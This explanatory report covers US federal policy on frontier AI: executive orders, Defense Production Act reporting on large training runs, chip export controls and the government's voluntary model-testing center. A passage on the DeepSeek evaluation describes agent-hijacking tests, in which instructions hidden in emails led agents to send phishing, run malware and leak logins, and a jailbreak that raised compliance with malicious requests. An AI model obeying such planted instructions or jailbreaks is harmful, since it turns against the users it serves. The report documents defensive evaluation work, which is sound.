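# US Federal Policy on Frontier AI Model Evaluation and AI Chip Export Controls

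## The agencies, the laws and the basic terms

The United States has no general statute on artificial intelligence. Federal policy on frontier models consists of executive orders, voluntary agreements between agencies and AI companies, and export rules on the chips that companies use to train and run the models. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Since 2022 the government has restricted the sale of advanced chips abroad, above all to China, and has evaluated models, which means running structured tests of what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. In June 2026 it also applied an export control to AI models that a company had already released.

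Evaluation has depended mostly on the companies' consent, but export controls are mandatory, and a company that knowingly ships a controlled chip without a license risks prosecution. This difference comes from the law behind each policy, particularly whether a statute backs the president's instruction.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. Presidents have issued executive orders since George Washington, although the Constitution does not mention them and no statute grants a general power to issue them. An order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report for Congress's nonpartisan research service.

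Within those limits, a president can act quickly, for example by telling the Commerce Department to write a testing standard or the National Security Agency to build a benchmark, with a deadline for each. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) points out that he cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. He also cannot create a new duty for a private company by executive order alone. Executive orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly," according to a 1957 House committee staff study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001). A president can require a company to file a report or apply for a license only if a statute already allows him to.

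The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held that Truman had no authority to do so. Courts still use the framework in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act, weakest when the act goes against the will of Congress, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

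Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required some developers to report on their largest training runs. It could do so because it invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets deadlines for agencies but only invites developers to give the government early access to their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this voluntary design leaves a gap if major developers decline, and that funding for some of the new work is unclear because the order relies on existing appropriations.

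A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order as easily as the predecessor signed it. For example, in April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that relies on power Congress delegated to the president.

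Revoking an executive order does not undo everything done under it. The statute behind the order remains law, and a regulation that an agency adopted while the order was in force generally stays in effect until the agency changes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, quoting congressional researchers, likewise said that how easily a new president can alter a policy depends on whether it took the form of an order, an agency's policy statement or a rule. The title of a presidential document matters much less. A national security memorandum needs the same kind of legal authority as an executive order, and a president can use either to direct agencies.

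### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president direct industry for national defense and collect information from companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving titles. Under Title I, the president can require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies that expand the production of critical goods. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including the power that has mattered for AI so far.

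Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4555) lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as necessary or appropriate to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A survey of AI developers fits most easily under that clause.

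Under section 705, the president must issue regulations ensuring that a competent authority defines the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Officials may not publish what a company supplies in confidence unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. If someone refuses a subpoena, a federal district court can order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. Willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, a prison term of up to one year, or both. The fine would not deter a large AI developer, so the pressure to comply comes from the court order and the threat of prison for individuals. The section only authorizes collecting information, so it does not let the president stop a training run or hold back a release.

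Most of the act also has an expiry date, and Congress tends to renew it late and for short periods. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and a lapse as recent as October to November 2025. The annual defense act of December 2025 then moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law, H.R. 6500, extended it again; Trump signed that law on September 2, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of August 2, set the new date at December 11, 2026, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among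 the authorities that the signed law extends. As of October 29, Congress had not settled what would follow; Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) described another short extension as one of the likelier outcomes.

The information power might not end as soon as the act lapses. Section 705 gives the president that power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." But the code also marks Section 705 itself as terminating under the sunset clause, so a company that received a demand after a lapse could argue that the power had expired.

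A longer renewal before the House, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026. The bill would also narrow Title I, so that a president could give contracts priority only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. In mid-August the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate.

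### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the stronger of the two statutes. It gives the Commerce Department its main authority over "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Other laws cover weapons, and *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists them alongside ECRA. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

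BIS controls exports through licenses. Once it lists an item, destination, buyer or use, nobody may make the matching export without a license, which BIS can grant, refuse or attach conditions to. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom specified exports need a license, regardless of the general rule for their country. As under the DPA, the government can issue subpoenas, and district courts can enforce them. The penalties are much heavier than the DPA's. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. ECRA has no sunset date, so BIS does not depend on a renewal every few months.

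ECRA does not give BIS general power over conduct inside the United States. BIS can stop a chip from leaving the country, but the act does not authorize it to require a safety test before a company offers a model to American customers. The act reaches domestic conduct mainly through rules on foreign nationals in the United States.

Congress has asked for more information on how BIS uses this discretion. A law signed on August 19, 2025 requires an annual report to congressional committees on license applications for certain parties in Country Group D:5 (Thompson Hine, *President Trump Signs Law Requiring Annual Report on Export Licenses*, 2025). Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China.

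### How BIS makes an export rule

Most federal agencies make binding rules under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposed rule, which is not yet binding, in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and invites written comments, often for 30 or 60 days. It then reads the comments, revises the text and publishes a final rule that responds to the main objections and states when it takes effect. An interim final rule takes legal effect before the agency collects comments, sometimes on the day of publication, and the agency may amend it in response.

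BIS can issue export controls without first seeking public comment. With two listed exceptions, 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts work under ECRA from the notice-and-comment requirements and the ordinary provisions for judicial review. A chipmaker therefore cannot bring the usual suit claiming that the agency acted arbitrarily. It would have to make a harder argument, such as that the rule violates the Constitution or falls wholly outside what ECRA allows.

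BIS often asks for comments anyway. It issued its main chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 as interim final rules, partly because a long comment period would have given buyers time to stockpile. In September 2024 it proposed a rule under the DPA that would have required regular reports on large training runs, but no final rule followed.

Rules outlast executive orders because someone has to write their repeal, but the exemption also makes repeal quick. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration to sort countries into three tiers for chip licensing. By May 2025 Commerce had announced that it would rescind the rule. Companies can learn from such an announcement what BIS intends to enforce, but the regulations change only when BIS publishes another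 rule.

### The vocabulary of export control

ECRA's definitions are in section 4801 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, and the EAR add detail. A single shipment of AI servers can illustrate the first three terms, because American jurisdiction over a controlled item continues after the item leaves the United States.

- An export is the sending of an item out of the United States, physically or electronically. Example: a supplier in California ships servers with controlled chips to a company in Singapore.
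- A reexport is the sending of the item from one foreign country to another. Example: the Singapore company sends the servers on to Malaysia.
- An in-country transfer is a change in who uses the item, or for what, within one foreign country. Example: the Malaysian recipient sells the servers to a firm across town.
- A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Example: a chip designer in Texas opens controlled design files to a Chinese engineer on its staff who has no green card.
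- A license review policy is the stated standard by which officials decide applications. Example: under a presumption of denial, an applicant who wants to sell a chip to China starts from a likely no, whereas under case-by-case review officials weigh the particular buyer and use.
- An is-informed letter is a BIS notice, usually unpublished, telling one company that specified exports now need a license. Example: BIS writes to a toolmaker that it needs a license to supply a named Chinese factory, while its competitors receive nothing.

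The fastest tool available to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is a private letter imposing a license requirement on a company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets Commerce "inform" a company of such a requirement when it finds that an activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often as a first step toward a public rule. Just Security judged ECRA the most likely basis for the order that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received on June 12, 2026, but the government had not disclosed the order's text or legal grounds.

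### Who does what

Three of the relevant bodies are in the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules, decides license applications together with other departments and investigates violations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. Inside NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

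The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government systems. Under Order 14409, it also leads the work on classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies and advises operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

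The Treasury Department, better known for taxes and sanctions, leads the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Order 14409 created, an exchange through which companies and agencies share software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse goes by the name Gold Eagle. Industry groups told House leaders in July 2026 that it depends on the liability protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). (That statute shares the acronym CISA with the agency, and it now shares the December 2026 deadline with the DPA.)

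The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, so it has the expertise to test models for nuclear risks. It also helps review export licenses.

Two White House offices coordinate the other agencies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and technology, including AI. The National Cyber Director advises him on cybersecurity and coordinates cyber policy across the agencies.

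### Orders and rules, October 2022 to November 2026

The dates below are those of signature for orders and laws, and of release or publication for rules.

| Date | Instrument | Body in charge | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Interim final rule on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | BIS | In force, with amendments |
| October 17, 2023 | Interim final rules with new chip thresholds | BIS | In force, with amendments |
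| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 on AI safety | Commerce and other agencies | Void since January 20, 2025 |
| September 11, 2024 | Proposed rule on reports of large training runs | BIS | Never became final |
| December 2, 2024 | Rules on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools | BIS | In force, with amendments |
| January 15, 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | BIS | Rescission announced by May 2025 |
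| January 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179 on barriers to AI | White House advisers | In force; action plan out since July 2025 |
| July 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14320 on AI exports | Commerce | In force |
| August 19, 2025 | Law on annual export license reports | BIS | In force |
| January 15, 2026 | Rule on license review for certain chips sold to China | BIS | In effect since January 2026 |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity | Treasury, NSA and others | In force |
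| June 5, 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Defense, Energy and intelligence agencies | In force |
| June 12, 2026 | Directive on foreign access to two Anthropic models | Commerce | Text undisclosed in June 2026 |
| September 2, 2026 | Stopgap law extending the DPA | Congress | Expires December 11, 2026 |

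## Compulsory reports on large training runs, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require AI developers to report on their largest training runs. A training run is the computation in which a model learns from data, and for a frontier model it can use tens of thousands of chips for months. BIS carried out the order with a compulsory survey in January 2024, and that September it proposed requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order before the proposal became a rule.

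### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two duties. The first applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models." The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to the version it sold.

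These companies had to keep the government informed on three subjects:

- **Training.** They had to report current and planned training, including the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting it.
- **Model weights.** Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies had to report who owned and held the weights and how they protected them.
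- **Red-team results.** Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or misbehave. Companies had to report how their models performed and what they had done to improve safety.

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming, and Commerce founded the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in the same period. Until NIST's guidance existed, Section 4.2(a) required companies to report any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The section did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never tested for a danger had no results to report.

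Under the second duty, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. A cluster is a set of machines networked so that they can work on one job.

The order invoked the Defense Production Act as a whole. BIS later named section 705, which grants the power to collect information, as the specific basis. President Obama had delegated that power to Commerce in Executive Order 13603 (2012), and Commerce had passed it on to BIS.

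### The thresholds

A company cannot know before training exactly what a model will be able to do. The order therefore set interim technical conditions for reporting, based mainly on computing power, and directed Commerce to define the conditions that would replace them. BIS proposed changes in September 2024.

| Trigger | Order 14110 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same |
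| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, links over 100 gigabits per second, all in one data center | More than 10^20 operations per second, links over 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication. Biological sequence data means DNA, protein and similar sequences. Models trained on such data usually take far less computing power than general ones, so nearly all of them would have fallen below the general threshold.

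If each chip performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second, allowing for time lost waiting for data, 100,000 chips perform 4 x 10^19 operations per second. They would complete 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 290 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so 100 chips would reach it in about 29 days.

The cluster test uses a theoretical maximum instead of useful operations. If each chip in the example has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 of them reach exactly 10^20. Their owner would have had to report the cluster under the order even if it never ran a month-long training job.

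In its Federal Register notice (2024), BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said that 10^26 operations was more than "all or virtually all models in use" had required. The threshold therefore targeted the next generation of models. In January 2025, BIS used 10^26 operations again as the threshold for export controls on model weights.

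### From one survey to quarterly reports

BIS sent its mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The order called for information on an ongoing basis, but a single survey covers only one point in time.

Under the rule proposed on September 11, 2024, a company would email BIS each quarter if it had conducted a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an answer. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

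The rule would have covered American companies and their foreign branches, US citizens and permanent residents, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers would have counted as companies. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, which is small for firms that can afford 100,000 chips.

BIS's notice also attributes a fourth subject of reporting to section 4.2(a)(i), although the order lists only the three above. This subject was "other information" on safety and reliability, or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns, a category broad enough that BIS could have asked about almost anything.

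Public comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public tracker of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November, and BIS never finalized it.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A foreign developer can train a model without buying chips by renting them from an American cloud company. The order addressed this separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule published on January 29, applied to "infrastructure as a service," in which customers rent processing, storage or networks and run their own software on them.

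Under one half of the proposal, cloud companies would have to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. They would then have to verify the identity of foreign customers, including individuals who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. As the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) notes, Trump had first ordered such identity rules in Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, at the end of his first term.

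The other half came from Order 14110. A cloud company would have to report within 15 days when it knew of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a company could not avoid reporting by declining to ask. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. The American company has to report if it has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model.

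The report would identify the customer and estimate the number of operations, the start and end dates, and the chips in use. It would also describe any serious security incidents in the past four years and how the customer protected its model weights. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the order counted a model as potentially dangerous only if its training required more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the 10^20 test.

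The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. Willful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to $10,000 and one year under the Defense Production Act. A cloud company that hid a foreign customer's training run could therefore have faced a much heavier penalty than a domestic developer that hid its own.

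Industry objected to the burden of the proposed requirements and doubted they would work. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the effects on companies and on users' privacy. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued that the proposed methods would be ineffective. Some commenters had told Commerce earlier that skilled attackers would get around identity checks.

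Commerce replied to the cost objection by letting each company design a program for its size and risks, and by offering exemptions to companies that followed security best practices. It also decided not to require national identification numbers. The evasion objection is stronger for ordinary hacking, where an attacker needs only a small account and can quickly open another, than for training runs above 10^26 operations. A customer planning such a run might use a front company, but it would still have to pay for an enormous number of chips over weeks or months, and the cloud company would notice the order even if it was wrong about who had placed it.

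In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed this rule as a proposal. A 2026 rule on remote access also addressed the use of rented chips.

### Was this a proper use of the Defense Production Act?

Critics argued that Biden had used a law about military supply to regulate software. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, called parts of the order a "significant overreach" of the president's statutory authority. It cited the act's definition of national defense, which covers programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and a few other fields, along with "any directly related activity." It also argued that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible shortages and production crises.

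BIS made the government's case in its September 2024 notice, relying on the act's clause on industry studies. It pointed out that manufacturers were already putting AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software. To plan for this, BIS argued, the government needed to know how many companies could build advanced models, whether those models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS argued that even the red-team results had a defense purpose, since the United States might have to defend against an adversary with the same capabilities.

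The reply is strong for the basic facts about companies, clusters and security, which are close to what BIS asks for in its other industrial surveys on production, research and supply chains. The reply is less convincing for the open-ended fourth subject, and for a quarterly duty that was not tied to any particular shortage or procurement. BIS answered that AI was changing fast enough to need "an ongoing assessment." A court might have accepted that, since section 705 gives the president wide discretion over what information is necessary, but after Trump revoked the order, companies had no reporting duty to challenge.

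### Is computing power a good proxy for capability?

The thresholds measured the computing power used to train a model, but the government was concerned about what the model could do. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. A general problem with such thresholds is that two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability, because data and training methods also matter. As methods improve, developers can reach a given capability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold would miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones.

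The main reply is that the 10^26 threshold determined only who had to answer questions, not whether a model was dangerous. The red-team results were supposed to supply the evidence on capability. A company can also estimate computing power before training starts, but nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. A reporting duty based on capability alone would therefore have come too late to give the government advance notice.

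Section 4.2(b) of the order also required Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. Updates could have reduced both kinds of error, but BIS's notice mentions them partly as a way to limit how many companies the rule would cover as computing power grew. Raising the threshold for that reason would have made the rule more likely to miss a small but capable model. The proposed regulation also applied the threshold to a single training run and did not explain whether a company had to add up several runs on the same model. The threshold was a reasonable proxy for early warning about the largest projects but a poor guide to smaller ones.

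### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which also revoked many of Biden's other orders and memoranda. Its statement of purpose discusses diversity programs, immigration, climate policy and inflation, but gives no reason specific to AI. The order also directs the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate (Federal Register, 2025).

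Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), committed the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." It gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan and ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that conflicted with the new policy, and to grant any available exemptions in the meantime. The order also called for two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI to be revised within 60 days. It did not create a new reporting requirement to replace the old one.

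Commerce was therefore no longer required to collect reports from developers and cluster owners or to make cloud companies report foreign training runs, and the interim thresholds lapsed. But Order 14148 did not change the 2012 delegation of section 705, so BIS could still send AI developers an industrial survey while the Defense Production Act remained in force.

The customer-identification part of the cloud proposal also kept its legal basis, because Trump did not revoke his own Order 13984. In a letter to the House speaker on March 17, 2025, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he confirmed that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity remained in effect.

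The idea of a federal reporting standard returned in December 2025, this time as a way to override conflicting state laws. Section 6 of Executive Order 14365 (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.

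## The Commerce Department's model testing center

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the results of their own red-team tests. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department founded inside NIST in 2023, handled the government's own testing. The institute continued after the order ended, becoming CAISI in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has never had the power to require developers to hand over a model. It tests models that developers choose to share and those that anyone can download or pay to use.

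### From safety institute to CAISSI

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that under President Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed evaluation agreements in 2024. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a wiki, dates the agreements to August and says the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the two governments' first joint evaluation.

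The institute's position weakened when Trump returned to office, and it had no part in the Paris AI summit of early 2025. On May 27, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the service he had in mind as a place where someone could ask whether a model was safe. "And we're not going to regulate it," he added, as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release renamed the institute but left its responsibilities largely the same. The name Lutnick announced in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropped the word "safety."

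The center kept its testing role, but the purpose of the work moved from safety toward security and competition with China. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name," which is a fair description of the testing. NIST (2025) kept the center in the same place and presented it as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Commerce also told CAISI to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

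The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also had to assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people use foreign systems, the state of international competition, and whether adversaries' systems contain security vulnerabilities or carry foreign influence. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* adds that the plan gave CAISI the lead on national security assessments of models and asked regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. If regulators did so, a test result could have legal consequences even though the test was voluntary.

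The center leads only unclassified evaluations. On other evaluations, it coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the intelligence agencies. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its priorities, which it calls "demonstrable risks." The list does not include nuclear weapons, which are the Energy Department's field.

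The second renaming changed almost nothing in the center's mandate. It followed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence," or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence." The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeat those of 2025 nearly word for word, with SI in place of AI. One of the few other edits removed the name of the center's partner in helping industry develop voluntary standards. The 2025 list, as the innovation-policy group SSTI reproduced it, named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, while the new list mentions only "NIST staff."

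### How a test works

Before CAISI tests an unreleased model, it reaches an agreement with the developer. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Action Plan and the secretary's directives. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, although Meta was not on the list.

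The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often give evaluators a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. Otherwise the model may refuse a dangerous request, and the evaluator cannot tell whether it could have done the task. An attacker who later finds a way around the refusal will be able to use any dangerous ability the model has.

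In its published work, CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are the refusals a model learned in training, from system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that scan requests and block some of them. In its most recent assessment, CAISI measured ability using versions of three American models with the system-level safeguards switched off, and measured how well the safeguards worked using versions with the same protections the general public gets. It left the trained refusals in place in both cases, so the measurements of ability may be somewhat low.

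The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret questions and methods. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

In return, the company gets information about weaknesses in its product. NIST's announcement refers to "driving voluntary product improvements," which means the company decides what to fix and when to release. The announcement doesn't mention any approval a developer must wait for, or commit CAISI to publishing a report on each test. The three detailed assessments described below are all of Chinese models, which CAISI could test without an agreement because the developers had published the weights. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the models on cloud servers it controlled.

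The government may have more leverage as a customer. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, test AI models before federal employees use them. The two agencies planned guidelines and checklists that others could adopt. Around the same time, the GSA published a draft contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate the AI systems it buys, including for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content," according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. A vendor that refused such a test would have to give up the contract. The GSA did not tell FedScoop whether it would make the results public.

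### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI's first large evaluation under the Action Plan compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

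The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more.

The gap was wider on security. In an agent hijacking test, the evaluator hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for its user, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on the user's login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model does not refuse it. R1-0528 then complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

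CAISI also found four times as many inaccurate or misleading statements matching Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers as in those of the U.S. models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, which CAISI presented as a reason the weaknesses mattered.

In his statement on the results, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." The evaluation supports the first claim for the models it tested, but the second depends partly on things it did not measure, such as whether a company could protect a DeepSeek model with its own filters.

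The finding on price is the weakest part of the evaluation. NIST's headline claim was that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models," but it based this on only one American model, which cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Such a comparison depends heavily on which American model the evaluator picks.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

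CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored nearly as high as the American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but it did worse on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report, including a private one that CAISI had built.

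The eight-month figure relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties together from the scores of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

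NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives V4 Pro a score of 800 on that scale and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, each with a margin of 28 points. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 13 under the evaluation's formula. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

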